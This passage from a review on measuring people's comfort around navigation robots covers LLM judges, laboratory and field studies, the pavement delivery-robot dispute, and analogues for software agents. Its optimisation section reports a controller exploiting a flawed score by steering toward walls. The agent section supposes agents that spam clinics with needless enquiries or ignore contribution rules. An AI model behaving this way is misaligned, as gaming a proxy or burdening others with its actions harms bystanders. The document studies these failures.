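The researchers then showed eight-second replays to 100 other people and paid them a bonus for each correct guess. These onlookers guessed the exact competence rating on the five-point scale 40 per cent of the time when they saw a plan of everyone's movements, but 19 per cent of the time, about the same as random guessing, when they saw only an animation of the follower's face. A random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, reached 52 per cent using the movement data. A model trained on onlookers' opinions may therefore predict those opinions well but still predict poorly how the person beside the robot felt.

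### Language models as judges

Collecting thousands of ratings takes months, so researchers have tried giving a language model a few rated examples instead. Zhang, Tsoi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Few-Shot Inference of Human Perceptions of Robot Performance in Social Navigation Scenarios*. They invited passersby at two places on a university campus to follow a robot, and expanded an earlier set of real-world recordings to 404 episodes with 69 people.

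Each language model had to guess one particular person's rating, rather than simulate a whole group of survey respondents as in some other research. It received text giving the positions of the robot, the follower and other people nearby at one-second intervals over eight seconds. The test had equal numbers of positive and negative ratings, so random guessing would be right half the time.

Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini each judged competence correctly 67 per cent of the time when given four examples from other people. A random forest trained on the same four examples was correct 53 per cent of the time. With 64 examples, accuracy was 72 per cent for Gemini, 71 for GPT and 66 for the random forest. Llama 3.2 did little better than chance in either case. The researchers had removed neutral ratings, which made the task easier.

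Gemini's accuracy rose to 79 per cent when the researchers added four examples from the person whose rating it had to guess, a larger gain than it got from 60 extra examples from other people. People evidently differ in what they consider competent, which limits how well any formula that treats everyone alike can match their ratings. This also makes bystanders' reactions harder to judge, because a robot in a corridor usually has no earlier ratings from the people it passes.

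The researchers chose fast models that did not reason at length, and newer models are much stronger, so these figures are a poor guide to what current models could do. The models received only coordinates. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, could judge video from the robot's camera, but the researchers left that to future work. They also left discomfort to future work, so their results do not show how well a language model can judge comfort.

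### Performance in unfamiliar settings

A hospital that bought a learned measure would use it in a new building, often with a different robot and always with people who were not in its training data. Most tests change only one of these three conditions.

| Model | What it predicts | What was new in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SN26 | Score for the whole trip | Trajectories from the same mix of laboratories, simulators and raters | Correlation of 0.80 |
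| Causal model | High or low competence | People in the same virtual warehouse | 84% correct |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash with 64 examples | High or low competence | People at the same two campus locations | 72% correct |
| Causal model, simplified | High or low competence | Robot, building and task | Kappa of 0.88 |

The researchers trained SN26 only on trips to a fixed destination in indoor areas 6 to 10 m across, and chose its test trajectories at random from the same collection. The correlation of 0.80 therefore does not show how well SN26's scores would match people's ratings on a pavement or with a robot that guides people.

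The causal model comes from *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions of Social Navigation*. Its developers specified which variables influence which, such as the robot's rotation influencing its perceived competence, and then trained the model on the SEAN TOGETHER dataset. They tested it on each person's data after training it on everyone else's. It was slightly more accurate than a random forest (84 against 81 per cent).

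In *Can Causal Models Enhance Robot Navigation?*, Liang, Mitrevski and colleagues (2026) used a simplified version of this model, without retraining it, to score a real robot in and around their laboratory. They compared the model's scores with their own labels for 57 eight-second stretches of driving. When they separated high from low competence at a predicted probability of 0.6, agreement was 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and is 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa fell to 0.23 when they raised the threshold to 0.9.

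The result may be good because the question was easy. The model's scores correlated closely with how much of the time the robot stood still (−0.84) and how steadily it approached its goal (0.80). Both measures reflect whether the robot is making progress, which is easy to recognise in any building. The simplified model has no variable for people, so it would give a trip the same score whether the robot passed 2 m from a nurse or brushed his sleeve.

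### When a robot optimises the score

Researchers also use scores to decide how a robot should move. Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues suggest that developers could train robots to score highly on a learned measure, although they have not yet done so with SN26. This is a harder test of a measure than grading completed trips, because a robot that searches for the highest score will favour paths that the measure overrates as well as paths that are good. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people make it a target.

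In mild cases, choosing a path for its high score still improves bystanders' comfort, but by less than the score suggests. Suppose scores and comfort both follow a bell curve, and the robot picks a path that scores two standard deviations above average. Expected comfort is then 1.6 standard deviations above average if the correlation between score and comfort is 0.80, but only 0.84 if the correlation is 0.42. This calculation assumes that the relationship still holds for the chosen path, which it may not if the path is unlike anything in the data used to develop the measure.

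Liang and colleagues let their model take over the steering whenever it predicted low competence. They compared 30 trips made this way with 30 made using only the robot's standard software. Around obstacles, the model reduced path irregularity from 1.41 to 0.05. At corners, it reduced the time the robot stood still from 47 to 11 per cent, but the robot took a less direct path. On straight routes, where the standard software was already nearly perfect, the model lowered predicted competence from 93 to 81 per cent.

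In some trips, the model steered the robot towards or close to a wall. The model has no variable for walls, so driving at one does not lower the score. The researchers propose a safety filter that would let the model take over only when there is enough free space around the robot. This filter would keep the robot away from walls, but it would not make the score sensitive to a nurse's comfort.

Optimising an imperfect score can still produce better behaviour. *A Causal Approach* used the full causal model to redesign robot movements that the model had rated as incompetent, then showed the old and new versions to 80 people. Average perceived competence rose from 1.96 to 3.59 out of 5 in the ten scenes where the model had correctly predicted a low rating, and from 2.69 to 3.42 in the ten where it had wrongly predicted one. However, in one of the 20 scenes, the new path led towards a wall.

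The researchers limited the optimisation to small changes that would raise the predicted rating enough, and to combinations of movements that appeared more than five times in the training data. Both limits keep the robot's behaviour close to what the model was trained on. The researchers also asked people to rate the new movements, whereas Liang and colleagues evaluated theirs with their model's own score and with path measures.

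Optimisation can also go wrong when a correlation does not reflect cause and effect. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Social Navigation Signals in Corridor Scenarios* (Baldo, Castri and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated robot that sometimes flashed a light to ask people to make way. The signal helped once the researchers accounted for suitcases blocking the corridor. Without that adjustment it seemed to do harm, because the robot completed 63 per cent of its trips when it signalled and 84 per cent when it did not. The robot signalled more often when suitcases were in the way, and the light could not clear them.

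Baldo and colleagues measured successful trips, not comfort, and programmed the simulated pedestrians to obey the signal every time. But the same mistake could easily occur with comfort. If a robot slows down mainly in crowded corridors, where people are uncomfortable anyway, its records will show more discomfort when it drives slowly. A robot that optimised a score based on those records might learn to speed up.

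Testing a robot on the measure it was trained to optimise can hide such failures. *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a robot that was trained with rewards based on personal space and then evaluated on measures that included intrusions and minimum distance. A good result on these measures shows that the training worked, but not that people would be comfortable.

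They also calculated the social measures only for trips in which the robot reached its goal, since they reported collisions and timeouts separately. This can favour a robot that fails in difficult situations. Suppose one robot completes 50 quiet trips, intruding on people 5 per cent of the time, and 50 crowded trips, intruding 25 per cent of the time, for an average of 15 per cent. Another robot drives just as well on the quiet trips but fails on all the crowded ones, so its average is 5 per cent. Its success rate would reveal the problem, but anyone comparing only social scores would choose the wrong robot. Ratings from people who met each robot, including on the trips it failed to complete, would be a better test.

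## Laboratory, simulation and field studies compared

Who can rate a robot depends on where researchers test it. In a simulator there is nobody to ask, while in a laboratory researchers can ask volunteers, and in a hospital corridor they can ask nurses, who are busy working. Francis and colleagues distinguish field studies, where a robot meets people who have no connection to the researchers, from deployments, where it works for a long period in a building whose occupants know about it. They also describe staged events such as a "Robot Happy Hour", where invited guests socialise while robots drive around them.

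| Setting | Whom the robot meets | Can researchers repeat an encounter? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Programmed or recorded pedestrians | Exactly | The pedestrians' reactions are a programmer's guess |
| Laboratory | Volunteers who expect a robot | Closely | Volunteers have nothing else to do and may not resemble the public |
| Staged event | Recruited guests | Roughly | Guests still know that they are in a study |
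| Deployment | Staff or students who see the robot often | Roughly, over many trips | People learn to work around the robot |
| Field study | Passers-by | No | Causes are hard to separate, and few people answer questions |

### Pedestrians in a simulator

Simulated pedestrians usually either replay recordings of real people or follow rules for avoiding obstacles. A recorded person never saw the robot, so the replayed figure may walk straight into it where a real nurse would have stepped aside, which makes the robot look more dangerous than it is. Rule-following pedestrians tend to cooperate, like those in Baldo and colleagues' corridor, who obeyed the robot's light every time, so tests with them overstate how considerate the robot is. A developer could test a robot against both kinds and treat the results as a rough range, but neither includes a visitor who chases the robot or a tired nurse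 who refuses to move.

According to Francis and colleagues, participants in the 2022 symposium accepted simulation as a way to find problems, but not as a replacement for real-world tests. The *RESONATE* team found out why when they tried to include steering software trained by trial and error in simulators. Most of the programs had been trained with penalties for disturbing people, and in most cases these could not navigate reliably in the real world. Another popular program could make only one decision every two seconds on the robot's computer. At the top speed of 0.6 m/s, the robot would travel 1.2 m between decisions, which is the radius of Hall's personal zone. The team left all of these programs out of their testbed comparison and did not publish their failure rates.

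### Volunteers in a laboratory

A laboratory lets researchers change one thing and hold nearly everything else constant. *RESONATE* compared eight steering methods on one wheeled robot in an area of 4 by 5 m, with cameras that tracked everyone to within millimetres. Each method ran five times in each of eight situations, for 320 runs in total. Thirty volunteers rated the robot's safety, friendliness, naturalness and foresight without knowing which method was steering.

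The volunteers also rated the 42 runs in which the robot failed to reach its goal, including seven in which it hit a person, so a method couldn't improve its ratings by failing in the hardest situations. This mattered in the narrow turn, where the robot had to enter a passage as someone came out. The method that kept furthest from people (0.83 m on average, measured between edges) received the lowest overall rating, 2.38 out of 5. It finished only one run in five because it kept stopping in the corner just as the person appeared. The best-rated method scored 3.85 and kept only 0.50 m away. Researchers on a street might wait a long time to see 40 versions of that encounter.

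Five runs per combination is very few. After correcting for the number of comparisons, the researchers listed significant differences in turning, travel time, path length and distance. They advise treating the other differences as tendencies, which would include the contrast in ratings at the narrow turn.

The volunteers also differed from the people in a hospital corridor. They were 20 to 40 years old, 76 per cent were male, and most had some familiarity with robots. Each wore a tracking frame about 30 cm across around the neck. In seven of the eight situations, they were told to treat the robot as another person and change course only to avoid a collision. These instructions made the runs comparable, but they also removed much of the behaviour that researchers studying bystanders would want to observe, since people may not treat a robot as another person. In the eighth situation, a "curious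 person" was told to block the robot's way from about 50 cm. Someone who did this out of real curiosity might rate the robot quite differently.

Controlled studies can compare robots with humans, which street studies usually do not. In *Development and Testing of Psychological Conflict Resolution Strategies for Assertive Robots*, participants watched clips of 5 to 12 seconds in which robots drove towards the viewer down a neutral hallway. One clip showed a cleaner pushing an industrial machine, and another showed the same machine driving itself. This comes close to the human baseline that most ratings of robots need. However, the cleaner's clip always came last, so the order may account for part of any difference. Participants were also only watching clips, so they did not have to get out of the way.

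### People who get used to a robot

Testing a robot only around people who are used to it can hide collision risks. Francis and colleagues heard from symposium participants about robots that had a good record around developers, who had learned to keep clear, but then hit visitors. They give no collision rates, so the size of the difference is unknown. But a hospital that tests a robot on its own technicians for a month could miss the same problem.

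Habituation affects ratings as well as movements. Symposium participants reported that people new to robots forgave fewer errors than robot researchers did, and that researchers forgave fewer than the "wranglers" who look after robots all day. These were anecdotes, though Francis and colleagues cite studies that point the same way. They also describe an experiment in which people and a robot got in each other's way less often in a hallway after the robot had shown them how it signalled its intentions. If comfort improves during a deployment, the cause may therefore be changes in the robot or people's growing experience with it. Researchers could separate the two by asking newcomers and people familiar with the robot to rate it on the same day.

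Workers also differ from passers-by because they can't easily walk away from a robot they dislike. In *But Where Are You Going?!*, which brings together studies of warehouse robots at Amazon, Fraune and Knepper point out that an employee may have taken the job before the robots arrived and may now spend years beside them. The studies included four focus groups of six workers. Half had experience of a robot that had been in their building for over two years. Participants wanted robots to stay 10 to 15 feet (3 to 4.6 m) away, especially when moving fast.

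That is several times the 90 cm at which comfort levelled off in the Eindhoven corridor. The figures are not directly comparable, because the warehouse robot was a wheeled cage 1.8 m tall that moved at walking speed, while Pepper was smaller and much slower. The workers also named their distance in a discussion, whereas the Eindhoven participants rated actual passes. The distance the workers wanted may also be impractical. One of the two researchers worked a shift moving carts through walkways only 1.2 to 1.8 m wide, where people had to cooperate to pass each other.

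People can feel at ease near a robot without understanding it. When one robot stopped abruptly for no apparent reason, a participant concluded that it had good brakes and could probably stop for a person, though nothing the participant had seen showed that it could detect people. The researchers in these studies worked for the company introducing the robots. Participation was voluntary and answers were anonymous, but some workers may still have been careful about what they said.

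### Making room for delivery robots

For *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets*, Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti (2023) recorded about 12 hours of video of Starship Technologies' knee-high delivery robots in Milton Keynes and Northampton. They placed some orders themselves so they could film a delivery from the café to the customer. People on the street rarely paid the robots much attention, but they kept making room for them. Two pedestrians walking side by side moved into single file and squeezed past a lamp post. Another turned sideways and lifted a bag out of the way. A restaurant worker pulled in a trolley and waited for the robot to pass before putting down a traffic cone.

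A robot's own log would not record most of this work. It would show a trip with no collision, and any clearance that pedestrians created by stepping aside would count in the robot's favour. This is an inference, as Pelikan and colleagues did not examine logs or interview the people who monitor the robots. But the Eindhoven location trackers recorded the same effect when participants evaded a robot that came very close. Pelikan and colleagues warn that "accommodation does not imply acceptance". They also object to calling these people "incidentally" present, since their errands are incidental only to the robot's designer.

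Video also shows what led up to an event. In one recording, a window cleaner saw a robot coming, stopped work and stepped back to let it through. The robot slowed down instead of hurrying past as a person might have done, and the cleaner told it to hurry up and gave it a little kick. A tally of incidents might include this as abuse of a robot, even though the cleaner had first been courteous to it. The cleaner may also have been performing for the researcher who was filming, so observation can affect behavior even in a street study.

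A nine-day study in Sydney suggests that habituation doesn't explain people's indifference. Yu and colleagues staged their stuck robot on a campus when no mobile robots were operating there or in the surrounding region, and its novelty attracted far fewer people than they expected. Many people may simply be indifferent to anything on a pavement that isn't in their way.

Pelikan and colleagues describe how people make room, but not how often. In *Navigating Shared Space*, Marohn (2025) counted reactions in 25 encounters with delivery robots in West Hollywood. Eleven pedestrians veered (44 per cent), five slowed or stopped, and nine did not react. With so few encounters, the true share who veer could plausibly be from about a quarter to two thirds. The paper also lists 64 per cent of reactions as "neutral", which doesn't match the nine people who did not react, even after adding the five who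 veered by less than a metre. The paper does not report how often the same pedestrians veered around prams or other people, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the robots.

Field researchers can still compare robot behaviours. Raab and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Pedestrian Behavior Around Autonomous Cleaning Robots in Public Spaces*, found that one movement pattern, an offset rectangle, led to significantly more sidesteps close to the robot. However, field researchers cannot send the same pedestrian past both patterns in the same crowd. They can partly compensate by collecting many runs, as in a cafeteria study that Gao and Huang describe, which collected 488 over three months. Rare events may then recur often enough to analyse.

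Adding more runs to a field study does not correct for conditions that change between runs. Liang, Babel and colleagues (2026) tested the advice in *A Checklist for Deploying Robots in Public* with a robot in a university rotunda and found that rain changed how people used the building. More people than usual were there, and many stood waiting for the rain to stop instead of walking through. If one steering method had been tested on wet days and another on dry days, researchers could easily have mistaken the effect of the weather for a difference between the methods.

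### The same behaviour in two settings

The best test of ecological validity would show the same robot, moving in the same way, to laboratory volunteers and to people who had not expected it. None of the studies described here did that, so they cannot establish how much a laboratory setting raises or lowers comfort ratings, but some partial comparisons exist.

Street and laboratory findings on speed roughly agree. The Eindhoven participants generally disliked faster robots, but did not always prefer the slowest. *Pedestrian - Robot Collaboration in Urban Unstructured Environment* reports four weeks of tests on a city route, where higher speeds increased stress and lower speeds caused congestion. This agreement makes it more likely that both effects are real, but it doesn't establish a best speed, which probably depends on the width of the pavement and how many people are on it.

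Nonverbal signals worked less well outside the laboratory. Earlier laboratory work had suggested that a robot could invite help without speaking, so Yu and colleagues gave their campus robot a flag that waved and nodded, and later a two-note beep. Twelve of the people who came over said these cues had caught their attention, but nine of them did not understand the cues as a request for help. Two people who walked on thought the flag was greeting them. The laboratory and campus signals were not identical, so this is weaker evidence than a repeated experiment. Still, a volunteer who has come to meet a robot has more reason to work out what its flag means than a student on the way to a lecture.

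### Stopping people after an encounter

In an intercept survey, a researcher stops people just after they have met a robot and asks them about the encounter. Their memories are fresh, the encounter was real, and they did not come to the site to take part in a study. However, the interview has to be short, and people can refuse. In *A methodological variation for acceptance evaluation of human-robot interaction in public places*, Weiss, Bernhaupt and colleagues proposed combining questionnaires with observation in a field trial, which gives researchers some information about people who don't fill in a questionnaire.

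In 15.5 hours of observation at three places on a campus, Yu and colleagues saw passers-by help the robot 29 times, 12 involving individuals and 17 involving groups. They also interviewed 24 people who had engaged with the robot and 21 who had noticed it but walked on. Each interview took three to seven minutes, and five people declined or broke off.

The researchers also estimated foot traffic from 15 minutes of video at each location, which gives a rough idea of how rare the helpers were among passersby.

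| Location | Hours | People per minute | Estimated passes | Instances of help | Per 1,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavement by a faculty building | 6.5 | 7.3 | 2,850 | 14 | 4.9 |
| Main pedestrian path | 5.5 | 28.2 | 9,310 | 10 | 1.1 |
| Courtyard | 3.5 | 5.0 | 1,050 | 5 | 4.8 |

People walked past about 13,200 times, and someone helped about once in every 455 passes. But 24 of the 45 interviews were with people who engaged with the robot. This sample suits a study of why people help, which was the researchers' aim. It would be badly misleading as a survey of bystanders' comfort. Suppose the 24 rated their comfort at 6 out of 7 on average, and the 21 who walked on rated theirs at 4. The average of all 45 interviews would be 5.1. If the 21 represented everyone else who passed, the average for all passers-by would be very close to 4.

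The 21 people probably don't represent passers-by in general, because the researchers chose people who had looked at the robot, and most passers-by never noticed it. Nine of the 21 had not realised that the robot needed help. Another nine had realised but left it alone, some because it was somebody else's property and some because they felt unqualified. The other three were in a hurry.

Counts from the same study show how hard it is to learn about causes in the field. At the first location, people helped eight times in 3.5 hours before the researchers added the flag and six times in 3 hours afterwards. At the second, they helped four times in 2.5 hours with the flag alone and six times in 3 hours after the researchers added the beep. Either comparison would change if one more or one fewer group had helped, so the counts can't establish whether the flag or the beep made any difference.

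### Who is missing

People who see a robot ahead and cross the street may be among the most uncomfortable bystanders, but they will not appear in a close-up video or an intercept survey. A wider camera view could capture some of them. Researchers could also count how many people use each side of the street on days with and without the robot, although they would need many days to average out the effects of weather.

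People who refuse to take part may also feel differently from those who agree. *In the Wild HRI Scenario* describes a robot that approached office workers without warning. Thirteen refused to interact with it, one of them by putting his headphones back on, and the occupants of one office were very angry to see it in their doorway. A questionnaire given only to people who completed the interaction would miss these reactions. One busy woman asked the researchers whether she had to take part, which suggests that even an optional encounter can feel compulsory at work.

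Seemingly harmless details of a study can exclude disabled people from its sample. People had to bend down to read the request on Yu and colleagues' robot. Many wheelchair users would find this difficult, and a blind pedestrian could not read the request at all. Choosing interviewees by whether they looked at the robot would also exclude a blind person who heard it beep and wondered what was in the way. Both choices were defensible for a study of curiosity, but a study of comfort would need to recruit disabled people deliberately and ask them about practical matters, such as finding the kerb, as well as their feelings.

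### The dispute over pavement robots

Encounter studies miss some of the people represented in the 2026 dispute over delivery robots in Britain. Living Streets, a charity that campaigns for pedestrians, wants to ban the robots from pavements. Its *Pavement Overload* argues that blind and partially sighted people, wheelchair users, parents with prams and older pedestrians are most at risk and had no say. These groups belong to the never-surveyed category of bystanders.

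Business Matters' *Living Streets calls for ban on delivery robots as trials spread* (2026) reports a YouGov poll that the charity Living Streets cited in October. Sixty per cent of people in the UK said delivery robots should not be on pavements, and four in five saw them as a possible problem for people who are blind or have limited mobility. The charity did not give the sample size or the dates. Its petition page, *My pavements are not for sale*, gives the first figure as "half of Britons". The two numbers may come from different polls or different ways of counting the answers, but a reader can't tell which.

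Unlike an encounter survey, a poll like this asks whether robots should be on pavements at all, which is close to existence acceptance, and many respondents may never have met one. The second question asks people to predict other people's difficulties, so a large majority is not evidence that four in five blind people have had a problem. A campaign also has a reason to publicise the results that help it. However, a poll can reach people who have stopped using a street. According to the petition page, people say robots will discourage them from leaving home, and researchers who interview passers-by near a robot would miss anyone who stays at home.

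When people who dislike the robots avoid them, their absence can look like habituation. For example, if 100 people regularly use a street and 30 of them dislike the robots there, an intercept survey in the first week would find 30 per cent uncomfortable. If 20 of those 30 have started taking another route by the tenth week, the survey would find 10 uncomfortable people among the remaining 80, or 12.5 per cent, although nobody has changed their mind. A poll of the original 100 would still find 30 per cent uncomfortable.

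In October, Deliveroo was preparing to start robot deliveries in London. Business Matters quotes its chief executive, Miki Kuusi, as saying that people can easily think of fears on paper, but that robots blend in once they are on the streets. Pelikan and colleagues' video supports the claim that people pay the robots little attention, but it also shows that robots blend in partly because pedestrians make room for them. To test whether fears fade, researchers would have to question the same residents before and after the robots arrive, including residents who begin to avoid them. Planned trials in Britain may provide an opportunity to do this. A transport minister told Parliament in July that understanding the effect on pedestrians, particularly the most vulnerable, would be a key part of the trials.

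Incidents are another kind of evidence. Living Streets' *Delivery Robots* lists collisions with a man on a mobility scooter in Los Angeles and with a dog in Bristol. It also lists bans in Toronto in 2021, at the University of Pittsburgh after a robot blocked a student from reaching the only dropped kerb, and in a large part of Chicago after residents complained of clogged pavements and injuries. These cases show that serious problems occur. A distance measure would miss the blocked kerb, because a stationary robot can trap someone without coming near them.

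The list can't show how common such problems are, because it comes from a campaign rather than a city's complaint records and doesn't include the number of robot trips. Even an official count would need that number, since ten complaints in a month would be a much higher rate for 500 deliveries than for 50,000. Complaints might also rise only because the city had set up a phone line.

### Filming people who never agreed to it

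Studying real bystanders usually means recording people who have not agreed to it. Asking for consent beforehand would tell them about the study, and asking afterwards is impractical when thousands walk by. Yu and colleagues obtained verbal consent for interviews but did not seek it from people who only appeared in the video, and they blurred identifiable features. Pelikan and colleagues note that people in the UK have no expectation of privacy in public, but they still kept the camera on the robots where possible, avoided children and carried information sheets for anyone who asked. Both studies had approval from a university ethics committee.

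Another option is to put up a notice and let people opt out. *Behavioral Assessment of a Humanoid Robot When Attracting Pedestrians in a Mall* describes an experiment in which the researchers announced on a board that they were recording and offered to delete people's data on request, but nobody asked. They concluded that the opt-out had probably had little effect on their results, though they acknowledged that the notice may have caused some people to break off an interaction. The absence of requests is weak evidence either way, because people who read the board and left had little data to delete, and those who never read it did not know they could ask.

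The checklist by Liang, Babel and colleagues is a good indication of what experienced researchers now recommend. It covers 48 topics, which the team drew from their own deployments and refined in interviews with six other experts. Its recommendations include putting up data-protection signs and moving them if people can't see them, giving the public a way to request deletion, and blurring faces before transferring video. They also include keeping emergency exits clear and planning for accessibility; a blind pedestrian, for example, may need an announcement as well as a sign. Most of these steps protect people after a camera has recorded them.

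Researchers can sometimes avoid using cameras. The guide robot in *Development of a Personal Guide Robot That Leads a Guest Hand-in-Hand* tracks museum visitors with laser rangefinders, which measure distance without taking pictures. These measurements would be enough for many counts of intrusions and detours. But the lasers lost track of a person who stood behind someone else, and they can't record an annoyed look, so relying on them improves privacy but loses some evidence of discomfort.

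## Applying counts and path measures to software agents

Researchers need cameras or rangefinders to record how a robot moves around people. For a software agent, they can often use its log, a record of the messages it sent, the files it changed and the services it called. A log contains no distances or turns, so reusing counts and path measures requires finding equivalents in the log. What follows is mostly inference, because the robotics studies did not apply their formulas to software.

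### Counting broken rules

To count intrusions into personal space, a researcher needs a boundary, a way to detect when the robot crosses it, and a person whose space it is. Software agents can have boundaries too, in the form of written rules. A company may keep a list of people who have asked it not to contact them. A website's owner can set how long crawlers (programs that download pages automatically) must wait between requests, and count the requests that come too soon. An open-source project, whose code anyone can read and offer to change, may have rules about contributions written with AI.

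These boundaries have one advantage over Hall's zones. A do-not-contact list records what particular people asked for, whereas 1.2 m is only a hypothesis about where discomfort with a passing robot begins.

Crossings are easy to see for some rules and not for others. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that looked for AI policies in the 1,000 most popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub and found them in 118. Of those policies, 51 per cent required contributors to disclose their use of AI, and 74 per cent required a human to be involved. A researcher can check for disclosure by reading what the agent submitted. Human involvement is harder to check, because the log may show that the user clicked "approve" but not whether she read the code first.

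With software agents, the hardest part is often identifying who was affected. A robot's sensors detect the nearest person, but an email address in a log may belong to one person, a shared inbox or nobody. A burst of requests may slow a website for thousands of visitors or for none, so the number of crossings can't be treated as the number of people affected.

Even a perfect count of violations would lack construct validity as a measure of comfort, because it measures only whether the agent obeyed a rule. Suppose an airline's agent messages a woman on its do-not-contact list to tell her that her flight tomorrow is cancelled. That counts as one violation, but she is probably glad to get the message. If the same agent sends three offers a day to a man who never joined the list, his count is zero, even though he is sick of them.

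Rules also exist for reasons unrelated to anyone's comfort. According to research that Rahman and colleagues summarise, projects adopt AI policies partly to protect maintainers' scarce attention, but also because of legal risk and to keep opportunities open for newcomers. (Maintainers, many of them volunteers, look after a project and decide which changes to accept.) An agent that breaks a rule about legal risk may not have bothered anybody.

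Violations can be counted only where a project has a written rule. The study found no AI policy in 882 of the 1,000 projects. An agent that worked only on those projects would have no violations counted against it, even though some of their maintainers may intensely dislike contributions from agents.

A fair comparison between agents therefore has to include how often a rule applied. An agent might make 100 submissions, ten of them to projects that require it to disclose its use of AI, and fail to disclose it in five of those ten. Its violation rate would be 5 per cent of all submissions but 50 per cent of those where the rule applied. The second figure is more informative, and it doesn't improve when the agent moves to projects without rules.

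### Needless actions and other people's time

Path irregularity has two counterparts in software. A robot's unnecessary turning corresponds to an agent's unnecessary actions, and the detours people make around a robot correspond to the effort an agent causes others.

Suppose a user asks an agent which of 40 clinics have a step-free entrance. One enquiry to each clinic would be enough, but the agent writes to three addresses at every clinic, so it sends 120. Its excess is 80 enquiries, or two for every necessary one. If each enquiry takes its recipient four minutes to read and answer, the agent has used eight hours of other people's time.

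Whether that is a lot depends partly on what the user gained. Suppose she would have needed six minutes to write each of the 40 enquiries herself, but with the agent she spends half an hour in total.

| Who sends the enquiries | User's time | Recipients' time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user sends 40 | 4 h | 2 h 40 min | 6 h 40 min |
| The agent sends 40 | 30 min | 2 h 40 min | 3 h 10 min |
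| The agent sends 120 | 30 min | 8 h | 8 h 30 min |

With 120 enquiries, the agent saves its user three and a half hours but takes five hours and twenty minutes more of the recipients' time than she would have taken, so the total time spent rises by nearly two hours. The agent could have sent up to 52 needless enquiries before the recipients' extra time exceeded the time it saved the user. But a user who sees only the time she saved would be just as pleased with 120 enquiries as with 40.

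An agent's count of needless actions may not reflect how much effort it imposes on other people. An agent that opens one of its own files 80 times wastes computing power but takes up no one's time. Another agent might send only the 40 necessary enquiries, each so rambling that it takes half an hour to answer. That agent has zero excess actions but has used 20 hours of other people's time, much like the robot that keeps its own path smooth by making everyone else swerve.

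The excess depends on a baseline. A researcher can work out a robot's most direct route from a map, but has to judge how many enquiries an agent's task needed. If a third of the clinics never answer their main address, for example, some of the second messages were useful. The baseline could be the number of enquiries a competent person would have sent, or the smallest number in any successful run of the same task.

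The choice of formula matters too, as it does for robots. The excess is 80 per task, 2 per necessary enquiry or 0.67 per enquiry sent. If the researcher instead divides by everything in the log, 120 harmless look-ups would halve the last figure to 0.33, even though people would receive just as many messages.

The four minutes are harder to obtain than the 120 because the log doesn't record them. The log shows when a reply arrived, but a reply that came after two days may have taken two minutes to write. People who read the message and deleted it leave no trace. Researchers would have to time a sample of recipients or ask them how long they spent.

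The total also doesn't show how the burden is distributed. Eight hours could be four minutes for each of 120 people, which may bother nobody, or a full working day for one receptionist. If 120 users each have an agent that sends her one necessary four-minute enquiry, every agent has an excess of zero, but she still loses the day. No single agent's log records this combined load, so someone would have to count the enquiries the receptionist receives.

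### An agent rewarded for what others can still do

An agent that took the recipients' time into account might not send the 80 extra enquiries. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) proposed a formal version of this idea in *Be Considerate*. It applies to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, a number defined by the designer. Their method rewards the agent according to how well others can do afterwards, whereas some earlier methods for avoiding side effects penalised an agent for reducing its own future options.

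In the basic version, the agent acts alone until it finishes, and then others act in the world it has left behind. Until the last step it receives only its own reward, multiplied by α₁. At the last step it receives

reward = α₁ · r₁(s, a, s′) + γ · α₂ · Σ P(V) · V(s′)

Here r₁ is the agent's own reward for taking action a in situation s and ending up in situation s′. V is a value function, which gives the total reward somebody can expect to collect starting from s′. The right value function is unknown, so the agent has a set of candidates, each with probability P(V), and the sum is a weighted average over them. The discount factor, γ, makes later rewards count for less.

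The "caring coefficients" α₁ and α₂ set how much weight the agent gives to its own reward and to other people's prospects, respectively. The agent ignores other people's prospects if α₂ is 0 and its own reward if α₁ is 0.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues tested the idea in Craft World, a small grid inspired by the game Minecraft. Two agents took turns, and each had to collect wood, a hammer and the only key, make a box in a factory and leave. With α₂ = 0, the first agent left with the key. As α₂ rose, it began to return the key, and eventually carried extra wood and a hammer to the factory for the second agent.

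The researchers also let both agents act at the same time. In that version, α₂ sets the share of the other agent's reward that the caring agent receives at every step. The results below are for α₁ = 1.

| α₂ | What the caring agent does | Its reward | The other's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | Keeps the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| 0.011 to 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 | −58 |
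| Above 1 | Lets the other go first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The thresholds follow from the rewards. Returning the key lowers the caring agent's reward by 1 point and raises the other agent's by 90, so it is worth doing once α₂ exceeds 1/90, or about 0.011. Waiting lowers its reward by another 8 points and raises the other agent's by 8, so it is worth doing only when α₂ is above 1. Most of the benefit came from a very small amount of consideration, and more consideration only shifted an 8-point loss from the other agent to the caring one.

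The same reasoning applies to the clinics. Suppose that a second message to a clinic saves the user one minute on average but takes four minutes of the recipient's time. If reward is measured in minutes saved and α₁ is 1, the agent should send the message only if α₂ is below 0.25.

An agent that gives one person's welfare a lot of weight can make another person worse off. In a second example, an agent's shortest way out led through a garden whose owner lost 20 points whenever anyone walked through it. With a coefficient of 0 for the owner, the agent cut through the garden, and with a coefficient of 1 it went around. With a coefficient of 10, it gave up 50 points to build a fence, which forced a third party to go the long way as well.

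*Be Considerate* also has a version that only discourages harm. It replaces V(s′) with the lower of V(s′) and the value at the start, so the agent loses reward for making people worse off but gains none for helping them. In one example, several agents wanted to play with a doll. The basic version left it near most of them. A version that considered only the worst-off agent moved it to shorten the longest walk. The harm-avoiding version left it where it was, because moving it would have made one agent worse off. Because the harm-avoiding version compares outcomes with the starting situation, an agent also loses reward if a receptionist's inbox fills up for unrelated reasons while the agent is working.

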